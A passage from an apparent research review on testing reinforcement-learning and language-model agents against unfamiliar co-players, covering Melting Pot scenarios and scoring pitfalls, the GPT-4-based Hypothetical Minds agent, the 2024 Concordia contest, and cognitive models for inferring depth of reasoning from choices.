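4. The tester averages the focal agents' total rewards.

If m focal agents take part and agent i earns Rᵢ, the score for the episode is

score = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₘ) / m

If three focal agents join five bots and earn 10, 14 and 6 points, the score is the focal agents' average, 10, whatever the bots earn. The tester then averages this score over many episodes with different random draws of agents and bots.

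A scenario is in *resident mode* if the focal agents outnumber the bots, and in *visitor mode* if the bots outnumber the focal agents. Some scenarios in the first release had equal numbers of each. Resident scenarios mainly test whether a group's way of doing things survives a few outsiders, while visitor scenarios often test whether a newcomer can pick up the local convention.

Resident scores depend mostly on how the focal agents treat one another. With seven focal agents and one bot, each focal agent has six familiar co-players and one stranger, so a focal agent choosing partners at random would meet the stranger in only one encounter in seven. A visitor scenario with a single focal agent is a better test of how an agent deals with strangers, because every partner is new.

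The first release also had a *universalization mode*, which fills every place with copies of one agent. This exposes agents that rely on others to do a different job. In a game about keeping two chemical cycles running, agents trained with an algorithm called OPRE averaged 237.9 points with their training partners and between 139 and 178 with strangers, but only 1.5 in universalization mode. Some of the agents had become specialists, so a team of their copies left part of the work undone.

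### How researchers make the bots

The designer of a bot first decides how it should behave, then chooses rewards to produce that behaviour. The software registers events, such as a player eating an apple or hitting someone with a beam, and the designer can attach a reward to any of them. A bot that earns points for picking up rocks learns to specialise in that. Bots for Capture the Flag got 1 point for hitting an opponent, 5 for picking up the opposing team's flag and 25 for capturing it.

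It is hard to train an agent with a single reward to follow a rule such as "clean the river only if others are cleaning it". For these cases the researchers trained a network, called a *puppet*, that receives a goal as an extra input. During training the goal switched at random intervals, and the network earned reward for following the current one. During the test, a few lines of ordinary code set the goal to cleaning if other players were cleaning, and to eating apples otherwise.

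In the final quality check, candidate bots play 10 to 30 episodes with other bots, and the researchers reject any that haven't learned the intended behaviour.

Many of the bots therefore combine learned movement with a scripted strategy. A neural network controls how the bot reaches the river, but a programmer decided when it should go there. Such a bot is still a conditional script in the sense used in the previous sections, and an agent can beat it by learning the rule. Other bots have no script. The designers made some of these very aggressive by giving them the game's normal rewards but training them alongside players that earned extra points for attacking.

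The designers could also use a simple penalty to produce behaviour that looks social. In one game, pairs of players have to guard a room with two entrances and avoid eating so many of its apples that none grow back. Leibo and colleagues knew from earlier work that agents had great difficulty learning to trust each other to do this, so to create good partners they penalised bots for crossing an invisible line down the middle of the room. Each bot learned to treat the line as a wall, so it guarded one entrance and ate apples only on its own side. A focal agent could rely on this partner, but the partner's behaviour doesn't show that it trusted the focal agent.

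### Frozen and learning co-players

The bots' weights are frozen, so they can respond to the focal agent within an episode but don't learn from one episode to the next. A trick that works on a bot in one episode is just as likely to work in the next.

Keeping the bots' behaviour fixed makes them part of the environment. Leibo and colleagues point out that this turns a game for N players into a game for the m focal players, with the bots' behaviour built into the rules. With only one focal agent, it becomes a game for one player, as Chakraborty and Stone found for scripts with short memories. An agent that could practise in the scenario might master it by trial and error without representing anyone's beliefs. The protocol prevents this by keeping the agents away from the bots until the test.

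Bots that kept learning would also test whether the focal agent notices its opponents adapting. Suppose the agent discovers that it can win by picking up a rock in full view and then switching to scissors. This could work against a frozen bot for a thousand episodes, but a learning bot would gradually come to expect the switch, and the agent would have to notice the change.

Learning bots would be harder to use in a benchmark, though, because the first agent tested would change them for the second. A tester could restore the saved weights before each session, but the bots would still develop differently with each agent. Frozen bots give every agent the same starting opponents, even years apart. A k-ToM opponent is a compromise because it learns about the player during a match, but uses known equations and can be reset exactly.

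### Collecting a strategy where others can see

A family of substrates with names ending in "in the matrix" turns simple games such as Rock, Paper, Scissors and Chicken into physical ones. A player doesn't just announce "rock". It walks around a map picking up rocks, papers and scissors, and then fires a beam at another player to start an encounter. The items it carries determine how it plays. If it has ρᵢ items of kind i, the weight on that move is

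vᵢ = ρᵢ / (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_K)

where K is the number of kinds. Each player receives the average payoff that these weights would produce in the ordinary game.

In Rock, Paper, Scissors, everyone starts with one of each item. A player that collects five rocks has six rocks, one paper and one pair of scissors, so it plays the mix 0.75/0.125/0.125. A rival that has collected five papers plays 0.125/0.75/0.125. The paper player's chance of winning a draw from these mixes is

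(0.75 × 0.75) + (0.125 × 0.125) + (0.125 × 0.125) ≈ 0.59

and its chance of losing is

(0.75 × 0.125) + (0.125 × 0.75) + (0.125 × 0.125) ≈ 0.20

It therefore earns about 0.39 of the points for a full victory. A full victory was worth 1 point in the first release and 10 in the second, so the encounter now earns about 3.9.

There is a shorter way to calculate this. The three starting items cancel out, because an even mix earns zero on average against anything. If a player has collected only the right counter, a items of it, and its opponent has collected b items of one kind, the player earns this share of a full victory:

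[a / (a + 3)] × [b / (b + 3)]

With five items each, that is 5/8 × 5/8 = 0.39. A player that collects five items of a random kind is equally likely to win, lose or tie against the rock player, so it averages zero. Even one well-chosen paper yields 1/4 × 5/8, or about 0.16. Scouting is therefore worthwhile, even if it leaves less time to collect.

Players can't see what their opponents carry. They can watch what others pick up, but in the two-player game they see an area of only 5 × 5 squares. They can also notice which items have disappeared from the map. To do well, an agent has to infer what its opponent is carrying from this indirect evidence, which an ordinary game of Rock, Paper, Scissors doesn't require.

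The game also allows bluffing. Agapiou and colleagues include "gullible" bots, which learned to counter opponents that specialise in one item. Suppose a focal agent picks up one rock where such a bot can see it. The bot starts collecting papers, and the agent then collects five scissors. The agent ends up with two rocks, one paper and six scissors, and earns

4/9 × 5/8 ≈ 0.28

The decoy rock lowers the agent's reward below the 0.39 it would get with scissors alone. But if the agent had kept collecting rocks, it would have lost 0.39.

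In games with two kinds of item, such as Chicken, collecting five hawks gives a mix of 6/7 hawk and 1/7 dove. The bots therefore never play the pure moves used in the earlier sections' calculations. The belief thresholds from Chicken still hold if q is the weight on dove in the opponent's mix, because payoffs are linear in the weights.

### What the first agents learned

The first release had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios. Leibo and colleagues trained small neural networks on each substrate, giving each agent a billion steps. They used two general-purpose algorithms, A3C and V-MPO, and a third, OPRE, built for games with several players. They also trained *prosocial* versions, which shared their rewards with one another during training.

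Good results in training often didn't carry over to strangers. These are the average scores for OPRE, with an agent that moves at random for comparison:

| Game and co-players | Self-interested | Prosocial | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, training partners | 7.1 | 22.8 | 0.9 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, six focal agents and two defectors | 7.3 | 6.6 | 0.5 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, visiting unconditional cooperators | 28.2 | 5.5 | 1.9 |
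| Stag Hunt, training partners | 29.5 | 41.6 | 1.2 |
| Stag Hunt, visiting hare hunters | 26.4 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Stag Hunt, visiting stag hunters | 34.1 | 16.4 | 2.7 |
| Bach or Stravinsky, training partners | 10.4 | 10.6 | 0.4 |
| Bach or Stravinsky, visiting players who always choose Bach | 8.9 | 1.6 | 0.1 |

A tester who saw only the scores with training partners would prefer the prosocial agents in all three games, but the self-interested agents scored higher among strangers in each one. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to the prosocial agents having learned only how to cooperate, which let defectors exploit them. This fits the second row, where two defectors reduced the prosocial score from 22.8 to 6.6.

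That explanation doesn't fit the visits to cooperators, stag hunters and Bach players, where nobody was defecting. Self-interested agents could gain by exploiting the cooperators, but that doesn't explain why prosocial agents scored 5.5 among cooperators after scoring 22.8 with each other. A rule in the first release may be part of the reason. After most encounters, the player with the lower payoff disappeared for 200 steps, and in a tie the player that had fired the beam stayed. Agents that share all their rewards gain little by firing first at each other. Among strangers, an agent that is slow to fire would spend much of the episode out of the game.

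The second release changed this rule so that both players disappear briefly after an encounter. In that release, the prosocial agents did best on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt. This is consistent with the old rule having held them back, but the comparison can't confirm it because the scenarios and the training method changed too. Still, a detail of the physical game could change which agents look socially skilled.

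Self-interest was a problem from the start in Clean Up, a game where apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a river. In both releases, only the prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random. Agapiou and colleagues conclude that succeeding across the whole suite would require agents that can shift between self-interest and concern for the group.

The second release has over 50 substrates and more than 250 scenarios, and lets players have different roles, such as predators and prey. Agapiou and colleagues trained each kind of agent three times on every substrate, again for a billion steps. Scores were close to random on the cooking games, Capture the Flag and Running with Scissors (the physical version of Rock, Paper, Scissors). On most other substrates, they were above random but left a lot of room for improvement.

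In the first release's two-player version of Running with Scissors, the self-interested agents averaged between −0.01 and +0.07 against a bot that always collected rocks. An agent that chooses its items at random also averages about zero. The bot was beatable, since an agent trained directly against it averaged 0.39. Self-play may have taught the self-interested agents to play almost at random, because agents that train together learn to punish any habit. They would then be hard to exploit but bad at exploiting a stranger with an obvious weakness.

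Agapiou and colleagues describe their results as a rough guide to what off-the-shelf methods could do without careful tuning. The agents were small networks that learned each game from scratch, so their failures aren't evidence about the limits of current agents.

### When the scores mislead

Raw scores vary widely between games, so both releases rescale them. If r is an agent's average reward in a scenario, its performance score is

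(r − worst) / (best − worst)

where "worst" and "best" are the lowest and highest averages among all the agents compared. Two special agents should mark the ends of the scale. The random agent provides the lower end. The upper end comes from an *exploiter*, which trains for up to a billion steps on the test scenario itself. Agapiou and colleagues report several cases in which this went wrong.

The exploiters were sometimes no better than the random agent. In the second release, this happened in scenarios from seven groups of games, including some cooking games, Clean Up and King of the Hill. Strong opponents can beat a beginner so consistently that it never learns which moves are good. In Clean Up, the exploiters failed instead because they were selfish in a game that required cooperation. In Running with Scissors, Agapiou and colleagues replaced the failed exploiters with ones trained by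 OPRE, and these did well.

When an exploiter fails, the other agents look better. In one King of the Hill scenario in the first release, the exploiter and the random agent both averaged −990.4, while V-MPO averaged −3.2. V-MPO therefore got a perfect performance score of 1, although it only roughly broke even with its opponents.

The random agent also beat every other agent in one cooking scenario of the second release, where a single visitor joined competent bots, because it stayed out of their way while the trained agents interfered. In a similar scenario in the first release, V-MPO agents had an average raw score of 125.0, OPRE agents 193.0 and the random agent 198.6, although none of them had scored any points when cooking with agents of their own type. The competent bots were evidently earning nearly all the points, so a visitor's score mostly reflected how well the bots could work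 around it.

In Coins, a game in which agents can cooperate or take points from each other, the random agent did so badly that the other agents looked good by comparison. If the random agent averages −200, an agent that never cooperates averages 0, and the best agent in the comparison averages 10, the uncooperative agent gets a performance score of 200/210, or 95%. Even if full cooperation would have earned 100 points, the scaled score would not show it. Agapiou and colleagues watched the agents play and found that none had learned to cooperate.

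The main score also doesn't measure how well the bots do, so an agent can raise its score by taking points from them or ruining a shared resource. Leibo and colleagues therefore suggest also reporting the bots' average reward and how equally they share it. On average, the bots earned more with prosocial agents than with self-interested ones. In Chicken, the bots' rewards were also slightly less equal with prosocial agents, probably because not every bot could find a cooperative partner to exploit.

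A tester should therefore look at the raw scores for each scenario alongside those of the random agent and the exploiter. If the exploiter did no better than random, the scale has no useful upper end. In team games, an agent that does nothing would be another useful comparison, since it would show how many points the bots earn without help.

### What a high score says about modelling minds

The overall ranking of the algorithms is poor evidence of social reasoning. In the first release, V-MPO came first, then OPRE, then A3C. In the second, a version of A3C renamed ACB came first, and OPRE, the only algorithm designed for several players, came last. Agapiou and colleagues think the ranking changed mainly because they had added PopArt, a component that keeps training stable when rewards differ greatly in size, to ACB. V-MPO already had it. If they are right, ACB rose mainly because of a training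 improvement unrelated to dealing with strangers.

More varied training partners can also raise scores. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) observed in *RPM* that agents in ordinary self-play improve at the same pace, so they see only a narrow range of behaviour. Their method saves old versions of the agents during training and sorts them by how many points the group was earning when each was saved. At the start of some episodes, it replaces each agent with a saved version from a randomly chosen level of performance. The focal agents practise with clumsy, mediocre and skilled partners, but never with the test bots.

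Qiu and colleagues report that this improved performance on Melting Pot by up to 402% on average. Percentages can exaggerate gains from a low starting point, since a rise from 0.5 to 2.5 points is a 400% gain. The method has no component for tracking beliefs, so agents can get better with strangers without a built-in model of other minds. The networks may still have developed something like one, because an agent with a memory that meets many kinds of partner benefits from working out which kind it is facing. The score doesn't show whether the agent represents its partner's expectations or only recognises a familiar pattern of movement.

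Comparing scenarios can help explain an agent's score. In Territory, players earn points by painting walls in their own colour and can drive each other out. One scenario puts four focal agents with a bot that does nothing, and another puts one focal agent with four such bots. Agapiou and colleagues suggest that agents that do well only in the first probably never noticed that the idle bot was harmless. They scored well there by behaving as usual, and only the second scenario gave a large reward for noticing that the bots were harmless.

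Running with Scissors allows a similar comparison. An agent that always collects rocks will average zero against bots that specialise in rock, paper and scissors, if it meets each equally often. An agent that earns points across all three is probably scouting. Playing a gullible bot then tests whether the agent can also exploit an opponent that watches it. However, the agent might learn "pick up a rock, then collect scissors" as a fixed routine, so a good score against the gullible bot doesn't show that it thinks about what the bot believes.

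The bots also have to be unfamiliar to the agents being tested. DeepMind released the suite openly, and Agapiou and colleagues, who avoided using the test scores to tune their own agents, rely on other researchers not to train on the test scenarios. But their report describes the scenarios and often gives the best way to play them, so a language model could have been trained on those descriptions. A tester can avoid this problem by training new bots with the same methods and keeping them private.

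New scenarios could also distinguish the fixed bluff from reasoning about beliefs. In half of the episodes, a tester could put a wall between the agent and the gullible bot so that the bot can't see the first item the agent picks up. Picking up the decoy rock is then useless and loses the agent points. An agent following a routine will pick it up anyway, while one that keeps track of what its opponent has seen should bluff only when the bot is watching.

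## Language-model agents against unfamiliar partners

The reinforcement-learning agents in Melting Pot spent a billion steps learning each game by trial and error. A language model can read the rules in its prompt and start playing at once. It can also write down its guess about an unfamiliar player's strategy, so a program can check the guess against that player's next moves. Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, built an agent that makes and checks such guesses, and tested it against Melting Pot's held-out bots.

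### How Hypothetical Minds guesses a strategy

The agent, also called Hypothetical Minds, is a program that calls GPT-4 many times during a game, with a different prompt for each job. In Running with Scissors, the physical version of Rock, Paper, Scissors, the agent takes these steps after each encounter:

1. It works out what the opponent was carrying. The game never shows this, but the agent knows its own items and its reward. If it held three rocks, one paper and one pair of scissors and lost about 2.3 points, the opponent may have held one rock, five papers and one pair of scissors.
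2. It compares the opponent's main item with what its earlier hypotheses predicted, and adjusts their scores.
3. It writes a new hypothesis about the opponent's strategy, such as that the opponent always collects scissors. The prompt includes the best earlier hypotheses, so GPT-4 can refine them.
4. It predicts the opponent's next choice under the new hypothesis and up to five of the old ones.
5. It chooses items that would beat the predicted ones.

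Each hypothesis starts with a score V of 0. After each prediction, the program updates the score as follows:

V_new = V + 0.3 × (r − V)

Here r is 1 if the prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong. Four correct predictions in a row raise V to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76. Once a hypothesis's V reaches 0.7, the agent relies on that hypothesis and stops writing new ones. If the next prediction is wrong, V drops from 0.76 to 0.23 and the agent starts writing new hypotheses again. Until the V of some hypothesis reaches 0.7, the agent acts on the newest one.

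These settings suit opponents that follow a rule strictly. If an opponent followed its rule only 80% of the time, the correct hypothesis would have an average score of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the agent would often drop it. Cross and colleagues describe the method as an approximation to Bayesian inference, but it gives every wrong prediction the same penalty, whether the opponent's actual move was slightly unlikely or impossible under the hypothesis.

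### Scores against Melting Pot's bots

Cross and colleagues used 30 scenarios from four games: Running with Scissors for two players and for eight, the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, and a cooking game in which a barrier separates the two cooks. They ran five episodes per scenario. They also tested three simpler GPT-4 agents with the same controls. ReAct reasons before it acts, Reflexion also reviews how its last plan turned out, and PlanReAct writes a general plan before choosing its actions. For the reinforcement-learning method OPRE, they reused the published Melting Pot 2.0 scores. The average rewards included these:

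| Game and co-player | Hypothetical Minds | ReAct | Reflexion | PlanReAct | OPRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scissors, always collects rock | 50.5 | 14.3 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 0.2 |
| Scissors, counters the agent's last choice | 23.2 | −2.3 | −3.5 | 21.1 | −0.1 |
| Scissors, gullible bot | 12.9 | 2.5 | 8.2 | 7.2 | 0.1 |
| Cooking, skilled partner | 628.3 | 225.4 | 292.6 | 402.9 | 21.5 |
| Cooking, partner that never moves | 426.8 | 383.7 | 398.1 | 292.6 | 62.0 |
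| Prisoner's Dilemma, always cooperates | 78.7 | 77.3 | 87.2 | 78.8 | 102.5 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, tit-for-tat | 52.5 | 35.8 | 33.9 | 42.2 | 37.4 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, average of ten scenarios | 40.8 | 39.2 | 37.7 | 37.8 | 48.8 |

Hypothetical Minds had the highest average score in every scenario of the cooking game and the two-player Running with Scissors, and in six of the eight scenarios of the eight-player version. It did best against bots that always collect the same item, which an agent can beat by keeping a tally. The bot that counters the agent's last choice is harder, because the agent has to foresee how its own move will change the bot's. Against this bot, Hypothetical Minds led PlanReAct by only 2.1 points, and each average had a standard error of about 5, so the two may be equally good.

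In the cooking game, ReAct and Reflexion did better with a partner that never moved than with a skilled one. Cross and colleagues noticed that the simpler agents got stuck trying to add tomatoes to a full pot. Hypothetical Minds did better with the skilled partner. At 20 points per soup, its scores correspond to about 31 soups with that partner and 21 with the idle one. Another reinforcement-learning agent, trained with PPO, scored 244 with the skilled partner but 0 with the idle one, apparently because it had learned to do only its own part of the cooking.

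The Prisoner's Dilemma results are weaker. Cross and colleagues list a lead over the other agents in every environment among the paper's contributions, but OPRE beat Hypothetical Minds in eight of the ten scenarios. ReAct, which has no step for modelling the partner, averaged almost as much as Hypothetical Minds. Cross and colleagues suggest that OPRE gathered items more efficiently, while their own agent often crossed the map for items after passing closer ones. They also point out that fixed rules can do well in this game without identifying the partner's strategy. Hypothetical Minds did beat all the other agents against tit-for-tat and against the bot that exploits its partner until punished. Against that bot, Hypothetical Minds defected first and then cooperated.

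Cross and colleagues tested reduced versions of the agent on the two-player Running with Scissors to find out which parts mattered. Asking GPT-4 for a hypothesis and a choice in separate prompts worked better than asking for everything in one prompt. Scoring old hypotheses against new outcomes improved results further, and refining them helped most against the bot that counters the last choice. GPT-4 sometimes found the right hypothesis by reasoning alone, but not reliably. Most of the benefit came from keeping any old hypotheses at all. Keeping more than three added little, and keeping more than five may have lowered the score.

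The agent's rewards were near zero or negative while it gathered information, rose sharply just before a hypothesis passed the threshold, and stayed high afterwards. Cross and colleagues take this as evidence that the agent exploits accurate hypotheses. But the rise partly follows from how the threshold works, because an agent that correctly predicts its opponent's item four times in a row, and counters it each time, will win those encounters and also push the hypothesis past the threshold.

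### What text adds and removes

Melting Pot gives its players a coloured image, but in these experiments GPT-4 instead received a list of coordinates for whatever was in the agent's field of view. To produce the list, Cross and colleagues wrote code that divides the image into squares and compares each with hand-labelled pictures of walls, items and players. In the cooking game, the code also labels the partner's actions, such as picking up a dish. GPT-4 replies with commands such as "move to (9, 5)", and a route-finding program turns these into single steps and avoids picking up unwanted items where it can.

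The prompts give the agent information that reinforcement-learning agents have to discover: the payoffs, advice to collect at least five of one item before an encounter, and a statement that opponents will almost always collect only one kind. Cross and colleagues write that the agent had no knowledge of which strategies it might face. Yet the prompt for writing hypotheses includes a suggestion that an opponent may play the same way every time, as several of the bots do, and instructions for recognising and exploiting this.

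However, the translation also removes evidence. In Running with Scissors, the part of the program that writes hypotheses receives only the record of past encounters, while sightings of the opponent go to the part that plans movement. The agent may see the opponent walk towards a pile of papers, but this doesn't affect its hypothesis. It therefore makes little use of scouting, one of the skills the physical version of the game was meant to test.

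An agent is supposed to beat the gullible bot by bluffing. Cross and colleagues say they did not design their agent to beat this bot. The agent won anyway, because the bot often failed to scout and kept playing the same strategy. A tester who saw only the agent's score of 12.9 might wrongly conclude that it had deceived the bot.

*Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (2025) formally describes games played through text. It treats every observation as a string of text and the agent's policy as a language model plus the components that connect it to the game. By this definition, the scores in the table measure GPT-4, the map reader and the route-finder combined. Comparisons among the GPT-4 agents are reasonably fair because they shared these tools. The comparison with OPRE is less fair in both directions, because OPRE had a billion steps of practice but was not told the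 rules. A tester can estimate how many points an agent loses through poor navigation by telling it the co-player's true strategy and measuring how far its score still falls below the best possible score.

### The contests of 2023 and 2024

Benchmark designers may unintentionally favour their own methods, and a contest with hidden scenarios reduces this risk. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition of this kind. According to AIcrowd, which hosted it, teams had three months to develop agents for four games: Clean Up, a many-player Prisoner's Dilemma, a version of Territory, and Allelopathic Harvest, in which players gain by all planting berries of one colour but disagree about which. Performance in held-out scenarios decided the winners.

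According to *Beyond the high score* (2025), the organisers rescaled the focal agents' average reward so that 0 matched the worst Melting Pot 2.0 baseline and 1 matched the best. A team could therefore score above 1 or below 0. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* compares the focal agents' rewards with those of the bots for the top 12 teams, and cites the comparison as a reason to judge cooperation by other measures as well as the focal agents' average reward.

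The next contest replaced the image-based games with text. Concordia is software in which a language model acts as *game master*. Agents describe in ordinary language what they want to do, and the game master decides what happens. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest* compares such worlds to tabletop role-playing games. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, report the results of the 2024 contest, which had five substrates:

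- **Haggling:** merchants negotiate the price of fruit.
- **Pub Coordination:** friends with different tastes choose a pub, and some pubs may be closed.
- **Labor Collective Action:** workers decide whether to strike for higher pay or keep earning their wages.
- **State Formation:** two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders.
- **Reality Show:** contestants talk and then play games such as Chicken and the Stag Hunt.

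Every team had to use the same small language model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so no team could win by paying for a better one. Teams submitted only the code around the model, such as the prompts and memory, and the rules limited how many times an agent could call it at each step. The final test had 14 held-out scenarios, with new settings and unfamiliar co-players. As in Melting Pot, the focal agents were a majority in some scenarios and a minority in others.

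The 25 teams' agents had much room to improve, averaging 0.426 on a scale from 0, the lowest possible score in each scenario, to 1, the highest. Smith and colleagues rescaled the scores this way, which avoids the distortions that failed exploiters caused in Melting Pot. Only five agents did clearly better than a baseline called the rational agent. Several teams said their agents had scored much higher during development, which suggests that the teams had fitted them to the practice scenarios.

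Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the skills they expected it to require. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower where the labels included persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Smith and colleagues conclude that agents lacked these skills, but the labels vary largely with the game. Their descriptions list persuasion for every game except Haggling, so agents could appear bad at persuasion only because Haggling was easier. Scenarios that vary the need for persuasion within one game would help to separate these two explanations.

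The ranking also depended on the co-players. In the first round, the entry in2ai_megamind led with an Elo rating of 1588, calculated from pairwise comparisons, and taehun_cgcal came fourth with 1564. This gap implies that in2ai_megamind would outscore taehun_cgcal only about 53% of the time. The top five entries and the rational agent then played one another. This time taehun_cgcal won, and in2ai_megamind had the lowest Elo rating of the six, although three other ranking methods put it fourth. The team behind taehun_cgcal had designed it to look for common ground among the other players while still considering its own expected profit.

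Some teams tried to take advantage of the protocol. When focal agents are the majority, most of an agent's co-players are copies of itself, so an agent that recognises copies can safely cooperate with them. One entry, Secret AIgent, included a clone detector. It finished 20th, so the detector evidently wasn't enough to win, but a high score achieved this way would have been little evidence of how the agent treats strangers.

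These results come from models released in 2023 and 2024. A brief search found no published Melting Pot runs with language models from 2025 or 2026, though some may exist. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) tests newer models, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, in cross-play. It varies how much they reason, and compares the probabilities a model gives to the legal actions with the agent's observed choices and stated reasoning. But its game, Cat & Dog, is much smaller than those in Melting Pot or Concordia. The scores above therefore shouldn't be taken as limits on what current agents can do.

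### Does a modelling step show that an agent models minds?

Hypothetical Minds scored higher with its hypothesis step than without it. The gain could come from modelling other minds, but the step also condenses a long history into a sentence or two, keeps useful summaries for later, and gives GPT-4 more chances to reason, any of which could raise the score.

Many of the hypotheses describe a bot's behavior without mentioning what it believes or wants. "Always collects scissors" describes a habit. Even the right answer for the harder bot, that it counters the agent's last choice, is a conditional rule about behavior.

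One of the reduced versions makes the mentalizing explanation less convincing. In this version, Cross and colleagues still had the model check and refine hypotheses but removed the prompts about the opponent's mind. In one example, GPT-4 wrote a strategy for itself instead of a theory about its opponent. This version did very well against adaptive bots but struggled against fixed ones. They infer that explicit theory of mind is crucial for recognising fixed behaviour. That would be odd, since a tally is enough to recognise a fixed habit, and mentalizing should help more against an opponent that reacts. A simpler explanation is that removing the prompts also removed the hint that opponents may always play the same way. This version also judged its strategies by rewards instead of predictions, so the comparison doesn't isolate theory of mind.

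The Concordia contest doesn't show how much modelling other agents helps either, because there were no versions of the entries that lacked only the modelling step. The entry synthetic_tom came tenth by Elo and between third and ninth by the other ranking methods. Its developers credited its performance to inferring other agents' goals and beliefs. Another entry, super_agent, came third by Elo and also considered other agents' mental states, but it combined this with a cautious strategy.

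A better experiment would compare two versions of the same agent. One would write down what the opponent wants and expects. The other would write an equally long summary of the opponent's moves and their results, without mentioning the opponent's goals or beliefs. Both would get the same hints and the same number of calls to the model, and both would predict the opponent's next move and check the prediction. If they scored equally well, the summary alone could explain the benefit.

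Five episodes per version would be too few, because Hypothetical Minds had a standard error of 4.7 points over five episodes against the bot that counters the last choice. With 20 episodes per version, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.3 points, small enough to detect a 10-point gap. Those 40 episodes would cost about $400 for each opponent, at the $10 per episode that Cross and colleagues report.

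If the version that describes goals did better, that might only be because its wording made a behavioural rule easier to apply. A tester could check this by changing the payoffs halfway through, for example by tripling the reward for winning with rock, and using an opponent that takes the new payoffs into account. The summary of past moves would stay the same, but an agent that understood what its opponent wanted could predict a change in the opponent's play before seeing it.

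## Estimating depth of reasoning from choices

Hypothetical Minds writes down its guesses about an opponent, but most players leave only a record of their moves. To infer how a player reasoned from that record, psychologists and economists write several small programs, called *cognitive models*, that learn from the game in different ways. They then check which one best predicts the player's moves. If the best one models the opponent's expectations, they take this as evidence that the player did too. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, applied this method to 2,099 runs of language models and to 251 people.

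### Fitting rival models to a record of moves

A cognitive model gives a probability to each possible next move, based on the game so far and on adjustable settings such as a learning rate. The researcher multiplies the probabilities the model gave to the moves the player actually made to get the *likelihood* L, then looks for the settings that maximize L. In a game with two options, a coin-flip model gives every choice a probability of 0.5, so over 150 rounds ln L is 150 × ln 0.5, or about −104. If a model gave each actual choice a probability of 0.6, ln L would be about −77.

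A model with more settings can fit better by luck, so researchers penalise it. One common score is the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = m ln n − 2 ln L

Here m is the number of settings, n is the number of choices, and a lower score is better. With 150 choices, an extra setting adds a penalty of about 5 points, so it is worth including only if it raises ln L by more than 2.5. Another approach, cross-validation, estimates how well a model predicts choices left out of the fitting.

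The method also needs two checks. The first is *model recovery*, in which researchers have each candidate model play the game and then fit all the candidates to the resulting moves. If the fitting can't identify which model produced the moves, it can't identify a real player's strategy either. The second is to have the best-fitting model play on its own and see whether it behaves like the player it was fitted to.

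### Three learners in the inspection game

Much of this work uses the inspection game, in which an employee decides whether to work or shirk and an employer decides whether to inspect. *Preserved higher-order mentalising during strategic interactions after medial prefrontal cortex damage* (Hsieh, Konovalov and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the employee earns 50 points for working when inspected or shirking when not inspected, and nothing otherwise.

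The simplest learner uses *reinforcement learning*. It keeps a value V for each action and moves the value of the action it chose towards the reward R that it received:

V_new = V + η(R − V)

The learning rate η controls the size of the step. This learner ignores the employer.

In *fictitious play*, the employee instead estimates the probability p that the employer won't inspect:

p_new = p + η(P − p)

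P is 1 if the employer didn't inspect and 0 if it did. The expected advantage of working over shirking is then 50(1 − p) − 50p, or 50 − 100p points. This is order-0 reasoning, because the worker tracks only what the employer tends to do.

Hampton, Bossaerts and O'Doherty proposed a third learner in 2008. In *influence play*, the employee also considers how its own move will affect the employer:

p_new = p + η(P − p) + κ(Q − q)

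Q is 1 if the employee worked and 0 if it shirked. The number q is the employee's estimate of how likely the employer thought it was to work, and κ is the weight on this second correction. An employee who works more than the employer expected now thinks the employer will relax, so p rises. The model calculates q from p:

q = 1/5 − [1/(5β)] × ln[(1 − p)/p]

where β reflects how consistently the employer acts on its expectations. If p is 0.5, q is 0.2. With κ = 0, influence play becomes fictitious play. Otherwise it corresponds to order 1, since the employee models an employer who is tracking the employee's moves. According to a 2010 review, *The social brain*, influence play explained people's behaviour in Hampton and colleagues' game better than two simpler strategies.

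Suppose p is 0.5, η and κ are both 0.3, and the employee works and is inspected. Reinforcement learning favours working again because it was rewarded. Fictitious play lowers p to 0.35, which gives working an expected advantage of 15 points. Influence play raises p to 0.5 − 0.15 + 0.24 = 0.59, which gives shirking an expected advantage of 9 points. But this is the only one of the four possible outcomes after which the three learners don't all favour the same choice.

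This overlap makes it hard to identify one player's strategy. Hsieh and colleagues fitted the models to the choices and response times of 122 people, some of whom had brain injuries. The average BIC was 306.3 for influence play, 307.4 for reinforcement learning and 308.4 for fictitious play. For a single person, the 1.1-point difference between the first two means odds of less than 2 to 1 in favor of influence play. Added up over all 122 people, it is strong evidence, but only if everyone used the same strategy.

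### Tracking the opponent's level with CHASE

Influence play always reasons to the same depth. Buergi, Aydogan and colleagues (2026), in *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization*, introduced a model called CHASE (Cognitive Hierarchy Assessment) for players who adjust their depth to the opponent. CHASE assumes that a non-strategic player tends to repeat its recent moves. Each move a has an *attraction* A(a), which changes after every round:

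A_new(a) = A(a) + α(I(a) − A(a))

I(a) is 1 for the move just played and 0 for the others, and α controls how quickly old moves lose weight. A level-0 player favours its own most attractive move. A level-1 player counters the opponent's favourite, as in fictitious play. A level-2 player expects the opponent to counter its own favourite, and plays whatever beats that counter. These levels are one higher than the k-ToM orders, so level 1 is order 0.

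A player using CHASE starts by assigning equal probability to each level of reasoning it can represent in its opponent. Like a k-ToM agent, it then updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, uses them to weight the levels' predictions, and chooses a noisy best response.

Buergi and colleagues tested CHASE on 553 people in nine versions of Rock, Paper, Scissors. It fitted better than competing models, and model recovery distinguished it from them. It did best both in games between people and in games against bots that followed CHASE's own rules at a fixed level. The bots might have given it an advantage, but that can't explain its result in the games between people.

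### Asking for a prediction first

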